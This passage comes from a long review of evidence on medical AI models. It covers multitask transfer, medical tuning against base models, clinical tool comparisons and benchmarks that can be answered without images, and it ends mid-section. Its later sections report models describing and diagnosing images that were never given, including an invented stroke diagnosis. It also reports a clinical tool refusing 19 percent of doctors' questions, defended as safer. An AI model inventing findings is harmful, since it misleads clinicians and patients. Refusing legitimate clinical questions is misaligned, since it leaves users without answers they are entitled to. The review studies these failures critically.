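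The claim closest to clinical reasoning is that Med-PaLM M showed "emergent" multimodal reasoning, an ability that appears only in the larger models. The evidence is qualitative. The researchers asked the model to decide step by step whether a chest X-ray from the Montgomery dataset was normal, and to explain its answer. In the published example, the two larger models correctly answered "no" and described a cavity in the upper right lung, which an expert radiologist judged the most important finding.

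Both models also missed a smaller cavity in the upper left lung. The 84-billion-parameter model wrote that the left lung appeared clear and did not mention a large dense area in the lower right chest. The largest model described scarring and enlarged lymph nodes, and the radiologist thought this description might refer to that area.

Both answers are a "no" followed by a short X-ray report, and Med-PaLM M had trained on hundreds of thousands of reports. Neither answer mentions tuberculosis or explains why a cavity would suggest it, so the step from finding to diagnosis is missing. The smallest model could not write a coherent report, but it got 120 X-rays right on the yes-or-no version of the test, one fewer than the largest model. Classifying the X-rays correctly therefore did not require the ability to explain the answer in writing.

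The 2023 preprint's abstract lists generalization to new concepts and tasks, positive transfer and emergent reasoning among its results. The abstract published in *NEJM AI* mentions none of them. It concludes that researchers still need to "understand if cross-modality generalization is possible", which describes the evidence more fairly.

### Unseen findings and unseen combinations

A better test of whether a model can recognise a new disease would include only abnormal X-rays, so that the model couldn't pass just by noticing that something is wrong. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that did this. Teams received more than 140,000 chest X-rays with labels for 30 findings. The organisers withheld the labels for six rarer findings, including goitre (an enlarged thyroid) and scoliosis (a curved spine). Every X-ray in that part of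 the test showed at least one of the six.

The winning team's AUC was 92.6 percent on the 30 trained findings and 80.7 percent on the six unseen ones. The runner-up's AUC fell from 91.9 to 67.1 percent. Four of the seven teams on the leaderboard for unseen findings did little better than guessing, with AUCs between 50 and 53 percent.

The winner's result shows real transfer to findings that had no training labels in the competition, and it is harder to explain away than the tuberculosis result. Dong and colleagues credit pretraining on paired images and text. But that pretraining may have included descriptions of goitre or scoliosis, so "unseen" may only mean that the organisers supplied no labels. The winner's yes-or-no answers were also poor. At the competition's fixed threshold, its F1 on the unseen findings was 11.8 percent, lower than the 23.0 percent of three teams that ranked images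 no better than chance.

In *Exploring Compositional Generalization of Multimodal LLMs for Medical Imaging*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what makes transfer possible. They sorted 106 medical datasets by type of image, body area and task. They withheld one combination, such as CT scans of the lung, and trained a vision-language model on others that shared its elements, such as CT scans of the brain and X-rays of the lung.

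Training on related medical data raised accuracy on one lung CT task from 47 to 81 percent, although the model had not trained on any lung CT scans. The same amount of unrelated medical data raised it only to 50 percent. The researchers count 37 of 43 such combinations of training data and task as successes, though some of the gains are only 2 or 3 points.

Training on a wide range of unrelated datasets left accuracy close to where it had started. Training only on related datasets did about as well as training on all of them. Removing the datasets that shared any one element with the target sharply reduced accuracy, even when the total amount of data stayed the same.

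This is good evidence against the idea that a model learns separate associations for each task and cannot combine them. The model could combine what it had learned about CT scans with what it had learned about lungs. But it needed training data for each part, so training on many tasks does not by itself prepare a model for a new one. If this is right, learning to call genomic variants should do little to help a model read mammograms.

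*CrossMed* (Singh, Ujjain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern on a smaller collection. Accuracy was 83.2 percent when the training data shared two of the three elements with the target, and 48.7 percent when they shared at most one. Many of the questions are yes-or-no questions with two irrelevant options added, so 48.7 percent is about what a model would score by guessing between "yes" and "no".

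Two of their other results make the 83.2 percent less impressive. That figure came from questions with randomly chosen wrong options. When the wrong options fitted the same type of image, body area and task, accuracy fell to 41.0 percent, so the model had relied heavily on ruling out answers that made no sense. When the training data shared no element with the target, accuracy was 58.1 percent, higher than with data that shared at most one. Singh and colleagues treat this second result as a sign of robust reasoning, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that shared elements drive transfer.

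### Does learning many tasks help each one?

A few researchers have tried to isolate the effect of learning many tasks by training copies of the same base model on different numbers of tasks.

The Med-PaLM M team trained a second 84-billion-parameter model without the task of detecting conditions on chest X-rays, then compared it with the full model on that task and on writing X-ray reports.

| Task | Score | Without detection training | With detection training |
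|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | Micro-F1-14 | 52.94% | 53.56% |
| Writing reports | F1-RadGraph | 26.08% | 26.71% |
| Detecting five conditions | Macro-AUC | 73.88% | 78.35% |
| Detecting five conditions | Macro-F1 | 43.97% | 36.83% |

Detection training improved all nine measures of report quality, by between 0.28 and 1 point. These gains are not independent evidence, because all nine measures score the same two sets of reports. Retraining the same model with the data in a different order can also change its scores a little. The paper reports no repeat runs, so it is unclear whether the 0.62-point gain on micro-F1-14 is larger than that variation.

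On detection itself, training raised the AUC by 4.5 points and lowered macro-F1 by 7. The model therefore got better at ranking X-rays by how likely they were to show a condition, but worse at answering "yes" or "no". It may have set the cutoff between the two answers in the wrong place.

The researchers present the higher F1 of the model without detection training as another case of generalization to a new task, but the task was hardly new. The instructions for writing reports already tell the model to state whether there is fluid around the lung, whether the lung has collapsed and how large the heart is, and the detection labels come from those same reports. At most, this experiment shows transfer between two versions of one task. It cannot show whether skin photographs help a model read X-rays.

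Other developers report much larger gains. *PaliGemma-CXR* (2025) compares one model trained jointly on five tuberculosis X-ray tasks with copies trained on one task each. The joint model did better on every task. It scored 19.4 at locating objects in the image, against 7.1 for the single-task copy. The developers think that learning to locate and outline things also helped the model answer questions about the images. All five tasks involve the same disease and type of image, so they have much in common.

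Cai and colleagues covered a far wider range, and their joint model still did better than the single-task models on all 25 datasets they compared, with an average accuracy of about 80 percent against 53 percent. But each single-task model trained on about 3,000 examples, while the joint model trained on all 25 sets and so had about 25 times as many training steps. On one dataset, single-task training raised accuracy only from 21 to 24 percent, which suggests the model had barely started to learn. A fair comparison would give both kinds of model the same number of steps.

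Joint training can also do harm, because all the tasks change the same weights. Suppose a model trains on tasks A and B, with shares *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> of the training. Each task has a gradient, *g*, which is the direction of change in the weights that would increase its loss fastest. Training takes a small step of size *η* against the weighted sum of the two gradients. To a close approximation, the effect on task A is:

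change in A's loss = −*η* (*w*<sub>A</sub> |*g*<sub>A</sub>|² + *w*<sub>B</sub> *g*<sub>A</sub>·*g*<sub>B</sub>)

The first term in the brackets always helps A. The second helps if the two gradients point in similar directions (positive transfer) and hurts if they conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is −0.3. With equal shares of training, the bracket is 0.35 and the model still improves at A. If A has only 10 percent of the training, the bracket is −0.17 and each step makes the model worse at A.

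*CURE* (2026), which describes a training method for X-ray report writing, says that poor weighting of tasks in the training mixture can let one task dominate and reduce overall performance, an effect called negative transfer. Chest X-rays dominated Med-PaLM M's training mixture, so its smaller tasks were at risk. The Med-PaLM M experiment removed only a chest X-ray task, so it cannot show whether the smaller tasks suffered.

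Google's MedGemma 1.5 scored higher than the first 4-billion-parameter MedGemma on 13 of the 18 earlier tests in *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* and lower on five. Accuracy fell from 73.4 to 67.6 percent on PubMedQA's research questions and rose from 64.9 to 76.8 percent on a set of eye photographs. The added tasks are only one possible cause of these changes, since Google also changed the teacher models and the prompts.

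*Two-Stage Mixture-of-LoRA for Multi-Task Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) notes that few researchers have systematically studied the problems of joint training. One remedy it discusses is adding small sets of extra weights that specialise in different tasks. This can reduce conflicts between tasks, but the more a model relies on separate weights for each task, the less training on one task can help with the others.

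## Do the gains come from medical tuning or from the underlying model?

Pretraining gives base models some medical knowledge. If a tuned model scores 70 percent on an exam, that score alone does not measure how much the medical tuning added, because the base model might have scored 40 percent or 69 percent.

To measure what medical tuning adds, researchers can give the same test to a tuned model and its base model. The two share the same design, size and pretraining, so any difference in their scores should come from the tuning or from how the researchers ran the test. Comparisons between unrelated models are much harder to interpret. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most of the medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones. According to the paper, this is not evidence against medical tuning, because the models also differed in generation,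 scale of training and overall capability.

### Med-PaLM M and its base model

The Med-PaLM M team ran this test with PaLM-E only at 84 billion parameters because it lacked the computing power to test the largest version. The table below gives percentage scores from *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* for PaLM-E and the Med-PaLM M of the same size, which differ only in their medical tuning.

| Task | Score | PaLM-E | Med-PaLM M |
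|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam questions | Accuracy | 28.83 | 46.11 |
| Summarising CT and MRI reports | F1-RadGraph | 8.00 | 33.96 |
| Slake-VQA image questions | BLEU-1 | 52.65 | 92.70 |
| Writing chest X-ray reports | Micro-F1-14 | 15.40 | 53.56 |
| Classifying skin lesions | Macro-AUC | 63.37 | 97.27 |
| Classifying skin lesions | Macro-F1 | 1.38 | 84.32 |
| Genomic variants, insertions and deletions | F1 | 53.01 | 97.04 |

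The gains are very large, but some of them come from learning how to answer. PaLM-E's macro-F1 of 1.38 percent on skin lesions is far worse than guessing. Given how common each diagnosis is in the dataset, picking one of the six at random would score about 14 percent, and always answering "basal cell carcinoma" would score about 9 percent. A model can score as low as 1.38 percent only if it gets almost nothing right, for example by answering "melanoma" nearly every time or by writing text that matches none of the options. The paper does not report which of these PaLM-E did.

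PaLM-E's AUC on the same task was 63 percent, which is better than guessing. AUC depends on the probabilities a model gives to the options, so a badly formatted answer does not lower it. The base model therefore had some information about the lesions that its written answers did not show, and tuning taught it to use the expected format.

Format cannot explain the whole gain, because the AUC rose to 97 percent. Med-PaLM M learned to tell the diagnoses apart, but it could have done so from the photographs, the patients' histories or both. The test may also have been easy. The researchers split the photographs at random, with the same proportions of diagnoses on each side, and they do not mention keeping each patient's photographs together.

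Slake-VQA has a similar problem. Its reference answers are short, so a longer answer loses points on BLEU-1 even if it is right. If the right answer is "liver" and a base model writes "the image shows the liver", only one word in five matches. Some of the 40-point gain may therefore come from learning to write answers as short as the reference answers.

Tuning almost certainly gave the model a new ability in genomic variant calling. PaLM-E is unlikely to have been trained on the images of stacked DNA fragments used for this task, and it could not have interpreted them before tuning.

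### Where exam scores come from

All three sizes of Med-PaLM M trained on the same 193,000 exam questions, but they learned very different amounts from them.

| Task | Score | 12 billion | 84 billion | 562 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam questions | Accuracy | 29.22 | 46.11 | 69.68 |
| MedMCQA exam questions | Accuracy | 32.20 | 47.60 | 62.59 |
| Slake-VQA image questions | BLEU-1 | 90.77 | 92.70 | 91.64 |
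| Classifying skin lesions | Macro-AUC | 95.57 | 97.27 | 96.08 |

After tuning, the smallest model scored only a few points above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions. The practice questions alone did not teach it enough medicine to pass an exam. The largest model was tuned on the same questions but built on a language model almost 70 times as big, so most of its exam ability probably came from what that language model learned in pretraining.

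By contrast, tuning on a few thousand examples was enough for the smallest model to do nearly as well as the largest on two image tasks, Slake-VQA and skin lesions. A large store of medical knowledge therefore seems to have made little difference there.

Larger models' higher exam scores don't settle whether the gains come from the underlying model, because a larger model may also learn more from tuning on the same questions. Without medical tuning, PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter language model inside the largest Med-PaLM M, scored 58.90 percent on MedQA with a few worked examples in its prompt. Tuning therefore added about 11 points, compared with the 40 points that separate the smallest and largest tuned models. The comparison is inexact because the base model was PaLM-E, which Google made by training PaLM further on images and robotics data.

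Google also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with instruction tuning but without the medical tuning that later produced Med-PaLM. It scored 67.6 percent on MedQA with a combination of prompting strategies, according to *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022). That is only 2 points, or about 26 questions, below the largest Med-PaLM M. Flan-PaLM had more elaborate prompts, so the gap might be wider if both models had used the same ones.

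These results support the elicitation hypothesis, which holds that instruction tuning mainly brings out what a base model already knows. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* similarly explains that the last stage of training has to bring out knowledge acquired in pretraining as capabilities.

### Language models before and after medical tuning

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models with their base models. The language models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Most of their developers had continued pretraining an open general-purpose model, such as Llama or Mistral, on biomedical text.

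Developers have often claimed large gains from medical tuning without carefully comparing the tuned model with its base model. Of the nine papers that introduced medically tuned models, three did not test the base model, and none checked whether the improvement was statistically significant.

Prompts were another weakness, because a model's score can change a lot with the layout of the question and the choice of worked examples. If developers pick a prompt that suits their own model and also use it for the base model, the base model looks worse than it is. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately, using questions that were not in the test. In one version of the test, they also restricted the output to the letters of the answer options so no model lost points for a badly formatted answer.

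The researchers used 22 sets of text questions, eight of them based on clinical notes. In one of the eight, the model had to decide whether a note showed that the patient had asthma, and in another, what an abbreviation stood for. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did significantly better than their base models in 26.7 percent of comparisons on the clinical notes, tied in 16.7 percent, and did significantly worse in 56.7 percent.

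The high share of losses suggests that medical training did some damage, since useless training should have produced mostly ties. Doctors' hurried notes are full of abbreviations and broken grammar, very unlike the journal articles that many of these models trained on. Further training on one kind of text can also make a model lose some of its earlier abilities.

Jeong and colleagues then tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical language models outperformed their base models on exam-style questions by only 1.6 percent on average, and they had no advantage on clinical notes. The two medical vision-language models showed little or no improvement over their base models.

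The researchers also repeated the comparison the way developers usually do, with one fixed prompt and no statistical test. The medical models looked better than they had under the stricter method, so part of the benefit reported in earlier papers may have come from how the developers ran their tests.

In *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?*, Dada, Koraş and colleagues (2025) compared 12 biomedical models with their base models on six clinical tasks and found that 11 did worse. They point out that earlier reports of gains relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, which may be a poor measure of performance in clinical work.

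Both studies are strong evidence against assuming that training on more medical text makes a better medical model. They are weaker evidence about generalist medical models such as Med-PaLM M, whose developers used instruction tuning on many tasks, not just more pretraining on articles. Jeong and colleagues did include the Med42 models, but had to leave them out of the exam comparisons because those models had trained on exam questions.

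### Models that read images

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested two pairs of vision-language models: Gemma 3 and MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters each, and LLaVA and LLaVA-Med, with 7 billion each. The LLaVA pair is less closely matched, because the general model was version 1.6 and the medical one was version 1.5.

The researchers gave the models four tasks, ordered by how many visual signs a doctor would need to consider. The easiest was detecting a brain tumour on an MRI scan. The others were detecting pneumonia on a chest X-ray, distinguishing melanoma from an ordinary mole, and recognising invasive breast cancer in a patch of tissue. Each task had 100 images, half of them showing the disease, and the researchers asked about each image in several ways.

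MedGemma had an average F1 of 83 percent on brain tumours, compared with 70 for Gemma, 66 for LLaVA and 25 for LLaVA-Med. Half the scans showed a tumour, so a program that always answered "tumour" would score 67. Gemma's and LLaVA's scores are therefore weak evidence that they could read the scans, while MedGemma's is much better evidence.

Most of the models were close to chance on melanoma and breast cancer. MedGemma's F1 on breast tissue was 38 percent, lower than Gemma's, even though almost all the medical images used to train MedGemma's encoder were patches of pathology slides.

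MedGemma's answers on pneumonia changed with the order of the options. It was right on 56 of the 100 X-rays when the options were "A) Pneumonia, B) No Pneumonia", and on 75 when they were swapped. Its F1 rose from 21 to 67 percent, which means that it recognised about 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases with the first order and about 25 with the second. It raised almost no false alarms either way. The X-rays were identical, so MedGemma could recognise many of these cases but did so only when "No Pneumonia" came first.

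LLaVA-Med was right on exactly 50 of the X-rays with each of the six wordings. Its F1 was 0 for the two multiple-choice wordings and 67 for the other four. These scores are only possible if it chose "no pneumonia" for every image in the multiple-choice wordings and indicated disease for every image in the rest, so its answers depended on the wording and not on the X-ray.

McLaughlin and colleagues rightly conclude that medical tuning gave no consistent advantage across the two pairs, but this understates MedGemma's result on pneumonia. With its most favourable wording, MedGemma was right on 76 of 100 X-rays and Gemma on 56. Some of that lead came from MedGemma answering more often. Asked directly whether pneumonia was present, Gemma declined to answer for 84 of the X-rays and was right on 15 of the other 16. But even with wordings that Gemma nearly always answered, it was right only slightly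 more than half the time. The samples are small, though a difference of 20 in 100 is unlikely to be chance.

Google also found gains from tuning in its own tests. According to *MedGemma Technical Report*, MedGemma beat Gemma 3 by 15.5 to 18.1 percent at classifying findings on chest X-rays and by 2.6 to 10 percent at answering questions about medical images. Google did not use the test datasets at any stage of MedGemma's development. McLaughlin and colleagues took their pneumonia X-rays from one of these datasets, CheXpert, and the two teams' findings on chest X-rays broadly agree.

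Google has an interest in the result, but it made some effort to be fair to the general-purpose models by prompting them to act as a medical or radiology assistant, which could raise their scores. The journal version of the report, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, adds that MedGemma beat much larger general-purpose models on some image tasks and lost only a little on non-medical tests. The most compute-intensive model in the comparison needed about 500 times as much computing as the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma. For a hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines, the lower computing requirement could justify medical tuning even if a larger general-purpose model were equally accurate.

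*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons and offers a way to reconcile the findings. It tested 18 models on 12 datasets of X-rays, pathology slides, skin photographs and eye images. In this paper, "generalist" means a model with no medical tuning, and "specialist" means a broad medical model such as MedGemma or Lingshu.

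Without further training, the medical models did best on the types of image they had trained on, though not on every dataset or in every family of models. When Zhong and colleagues gave the general-purpose models a small amount of training on each task, they often matched or beat the medical models that had received no extra training.

This second comparison is uneven because only the general-purpose models had been trained on data from the test's own source. Zhong and colleagues present it as a choice a hospital might face between using a medical model as it comes and adapting a general-purpose one. They also ran a more even comparison, in which both kinds of model received the extra training and the images were of types that medical tuning had not covered. The general-purpose models often did as well or better. Medical tuning therefore seems to help with the kinds of image it covers, and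 much less with new ones.

### The limits of small open models

Nearly all the pairs in these studies consist of open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers choose them because the weights of both the base and tuned models are public. Many are several years old, and the newest general-purpose models are far better.

This could bias the results in either direction. A larger model might gain more from tuning because it has more medical knowledge to bring out, but it may also already answer so well that tuning can add little. The results also depend on who does the tuning. A university group with a set of public journal articles cannot do what Google did with 33 million image-text pairs, so the group's failure would be weak evidence about Google's tuning.

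### General-purpose models against clinical tools

For the most advanced models, researchers have had to compare finished products. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general-purpose models with two commercial tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In the revised version, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all beat both clinical tools.

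The study used 500 MedQA questions and 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI developed. The published *Peer Review File* shows that the journal's reviewers objected to both. The questions are public, so the general-purpose models might have trained on them. In the study's first version, an OpenAI model alone graded the HealthBench answers, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers.

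In response, the researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies and added a test on private data. The test used 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked an internal version of GPT during their work. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had produced them. The general-purpose models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62. OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17, about the same as the 3.27 for the free AI summaries in Google Search.

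All 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models higher overall, although they agreed only weakly about individual answers. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, scoring 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher not involved in the study, said that this kind of rating favours general-purpose models because they are more fluent (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*).

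The reviewers also objected that the researchers had tested the systems under different conditions. The researchers used the general-purpose models through programming interfaces, with web search switched on, but had to type questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand. Those websites may add hidden instructions or limit the length of an answer. One reviewer suggested matching the length and format of the answers, but the researchers declined, arguing that doctors who use the product also see the answers in its format.

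UpToDate refused to answer 19 percent of the clinicians' questions. The chief medical officer of its owner, Wolters Kluwer, argued that refusing a vague or risky question may be safer, according to Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*. The study found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or made-up claims.

A second study reached the opposite conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and 187 from HealthBench. Spichak reports that OpenEvidence beat the general-purpose models in a preprint of this kind, and that the company helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

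The source of the questions may explain some of the disagreement. The NYU questions came from people who chose to ask a general-purpose chatbot, and the 620 came from people who chose OpenEvidence. Doctors learn what a tool is good at and use it for those questions. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes a tricky case to a general-purpose model. A fairer test would mix questions from both groups.

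Researchers can no longer use MedQA to settle whether the gains come from medical tuning or from the underlying model. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model answered every MedQA question correctly in September 2026.

These studies cannot show what medical tuning contributed. The companies have not disclosed how their tools work, so nobody outside them can compare either tool with its own base model. A clinical tool could do worse because its base model is older, its search brings up the wrong articles or its answers are badly laid out. The revised *Nature Medicine* paper accordingly limits its claim about specialisation to "particular tasks".

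### Does tuning bring out what the base model already knows?

If the elicitation hypothesis is right, a good prompt should achieve much of what tuning does, even though it adds no knowledge to the model's weights. Prompting has often done this on exam questions. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that puts relevant worked examples in the prompt, has the model write out its reasoning, and combines its answers over several orderings of the options. A general-purpose model using Medprompt matched or beat medically tuned models on standard tests. The worked examples supply some medical information, but far less than a full round of tuning. *OpenMedLM* reports that prompting can also outperform medical tuning in open models.

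For images, the evidence is mixed. McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether models could detect signs of disease but were bad at answering short questions about them. They asked each model to describe an image in detail, as if for a physician, then had GPT-5.1 make a diagnosis from the description alone. F1 rose by 10 to 23 points on tasks of moderate difficulty, so the short questions had hidden some of what the models could detect. On the hardest tasks, the descriptions did not help enough to overcome the failures. The researchers also found that, on some datasets, the vision encoders' outputs did not separate diseased images from healthy ones very well, which prompting cannot fix.

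Part of the experiment by Zhong and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. For diagnosis, they left the encoder of each general-purpose model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, so the classifier could use only what the encoder had already captured. The results were often as good as those of a medical model with no further training. General-purpose encoders therefore capture many medically useful features, even though nobody trained them to name the diseases. The extra training taught the classifier which of those features went with which disease.

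The hypothesis therefore fits the results on exam questions well and those on images only partly. It does not fit genomic variant calling, where the model learned through tuning to read a kind of image that was probably absent from its earlier training data. Some of MedGemma's gains may also come from knowledge that its base model lacked and that it acquired from a larger teacher model through distillation.

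When a generalist medical model appears to reason well through a written case, that ability probably comes mostly from its base model, which might do nearly as well with a good prompt. Medical tuning is more likely to explain the model's skill with particular kinds of image, but that skill may only be learned associations between visual features and labels.

To measure the two effects separately, researchers could tune one copy of a base model on medical tasks and another on non-medical tasks in the same format. Both copies would learn the answer format, but only the first would learn more medicine. Flan-PaLM is close to the non-medical copy for exam questions. None of these studies includes an equivalent for medical images.

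## Do the models need the image to score well?

On several widely used medical image tests, AI models keep most of their accuracy when researchers remove the images. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan. A model that scores well may still use the images, and experiments that swap one patient's X-ray for another's show that some medical models do.

### Describing images that are not there

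Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent 200 questions about images to frontier general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered 20 categories, from chest X-rays to car number plates. The researchers did not attach the images or tell the models they were missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time. When asked to check an MRI for signs of a stroke, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large bright area on the left side of the brain and diagnosed a stroke.

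The researchers call it a mirage when a model invents the input itself, whereas a hallucination usually adds a false detail to a real input.

The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the responses, counting as a mirage any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate depended heavily on the prompt. It rose to between 90 and 100 percent for most models when the researchers added a common test instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. Responses from the companies' chat websites mentioned the missing image more often than those from their programming interfaces, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that difference.

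The invented findings lean towards serious disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease, and these diseases included heart attack and melanoma. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment, so the experiment resembles an upload that fails without the software detecting it.

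### What the mirage score measures

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks, with the images and without them. They summarise each result as a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the image ÷ accuracy with the image

The models averaged between 70 and 80 percent. Average scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with the medical benchmarks near the top.

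These figures include lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right with images. If it guesses at random without them, it gets about 50 percent right, and its mirage score is about 71 percent even though the text gave it no help. This matters for VQA-RAD, one of the three medical benchmarks, because the version in this study has only yes-or-no questions.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for guessing by subtracting the chance score from both accuracies before dividing. Two of their benchmarks, neither medical, had almost the same raw ratio, 0.83 and 0.85, but their corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66.

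The table shows the results of applying both formulas to the scores that Asadi and colleagues published for two medical benchmarks. MedXpertQA-MM has 2,000 questions about clinical images, and MicroVQA has 1,042 about microscope images. Questions in both have five options, so the correction assumes a chance score of 20 percent. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
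|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |

Even after the correction, two of the three models keep more than half of their above-chance accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate with images, keeps much less.

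Results from the paper's benchmark-cleaning experiment also conflict with one of its main claims, that for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9 percent without images, and the images added 39.9 points. The paper's main results may come from different runs, however.

Some medical tests are harder to score well on without the image. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) reports that accuracy on GMAI-MMBench with black images stayed close to the chance level of 23.8 percent.

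The models scored above were not told that the images were missing. Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 after telling it that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when it was left to assume there was an image. On MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, accuracy fell in 23 of 30 categories and rose in five.

They suggest that a model left to assume there is an image uses hidden patterns in the test that it does not use when told to guess. They did not look inside the model to check this. A simpler explanation is that the two prompts differ in other ways, since the guessing prompt still included an instruction to answer from the image, followed by a statement that there was none. Whatever the cause, developers who screen their questions by telling a model to guess will miss some that models can answer without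 the image.

### Passing a chest X-ray test without X-rays

*ReXVQA* (2025) presents a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays from four US health systems. In its study of 200 cases, MedGemma scored 83.84 percent, higher than all three human readers, who scored 65.66, 69.70 and 77.27 percent.

Asadi and colleagues tested how much of such a score requires an X-ray. They tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions, with the images removed. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 about nine months before the benchmark appeared, so the model's pretraining data is unlikely to have included the questions. On the held-out test, the tuned model beat all the frontier models in the comparison and outscored the radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

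The result shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be guessed from the wording of the questions and options. Asadi and colleagues mention several ways this can happen in a benchmark, including distractors that are easy to rule out and recurring patterns in questions generated by language models. The text-only model could learn such patterns from 100,000 practice questions. The radiologists presumably had nothing comparable, so the model's lead over them reflects familiarity with the test rather than knowledge of chest disease. MedGemma's 83.84 percent is therefore poor evidence that it reads X-rays better than radiologists do.

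MedGemma may not have used the same cues. A model that never trained on ReXVQA may not know them, and it could have reached its score by reading the X-rays. Researchers can find out only by changing the images and testing MedGemma again.

Marcus argues in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that the text-only model's top rank is a sign that something is deeply wrong. Asadi and colleagues make the weaker claim that current tests often cannot distinguish reading an image from inferring well without one. They write that models may well use images and that not all high scores are invalid.

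A developer could fairly blame ReXVQA for including questions that can be answered from the text alone, since a model does nothing wrong by using every clue it has. But the score is then weak evidence of how well the model reads images, which is what the test was supposed to measure. The flaw in the test also doesn't excuse a model that describes an X-ray it was never given.

### Removing the questions that models can guess

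Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. They first test all the models they want to compare without images and discard each question that at least one model answers correctly. They then compare the models with images on the remaining questions. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions to discard, but they did not use it in their test.

Filtering with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as the candidates removed about three quarters of the questions, leaving 514 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 in MicroVQA. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 65.5 to 41.1 percent on MedXpertQA-MM and from 61.5 to 15.4 percent on MicroVQA.

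Luck accounts for many of the discarded questions. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on about 49 percent of the questions, so B-Clean would discard about half of a benchmark even if every question required the image.

The cleaned scores are also hard to interpret, because the cleaning itself lowers them. The cleaned test contains only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, so if it gives the same answers with the image, it will get every one wrong. Its score of 15.4 percent is below the 20 percent expected from guessing, but that doesn't mean the images make it worse than guessing.

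The rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched places but finished within 2 points of each other on about 500 questions or fewer, which is too close to rank them. Asadi and colleagues warn that the scores are relative and do not apply to any model left out of the cleaning, so each new model would require a new version of the test.

B-Clean provides good evidence that images help. With the images, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 52.3 percent of the questions in the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, or about 269 questions that it had missed without them. Guessing would have produced about 103 correct answers.

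### When the patient's history is enough

In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from Microsoft's stress tests of medical benchmarks. They picked 60 questions that they judged to require the image, all from an Italian state exam for doctors. Then they replaced each image with a blank one and ran each of four general-purpose models ten times.

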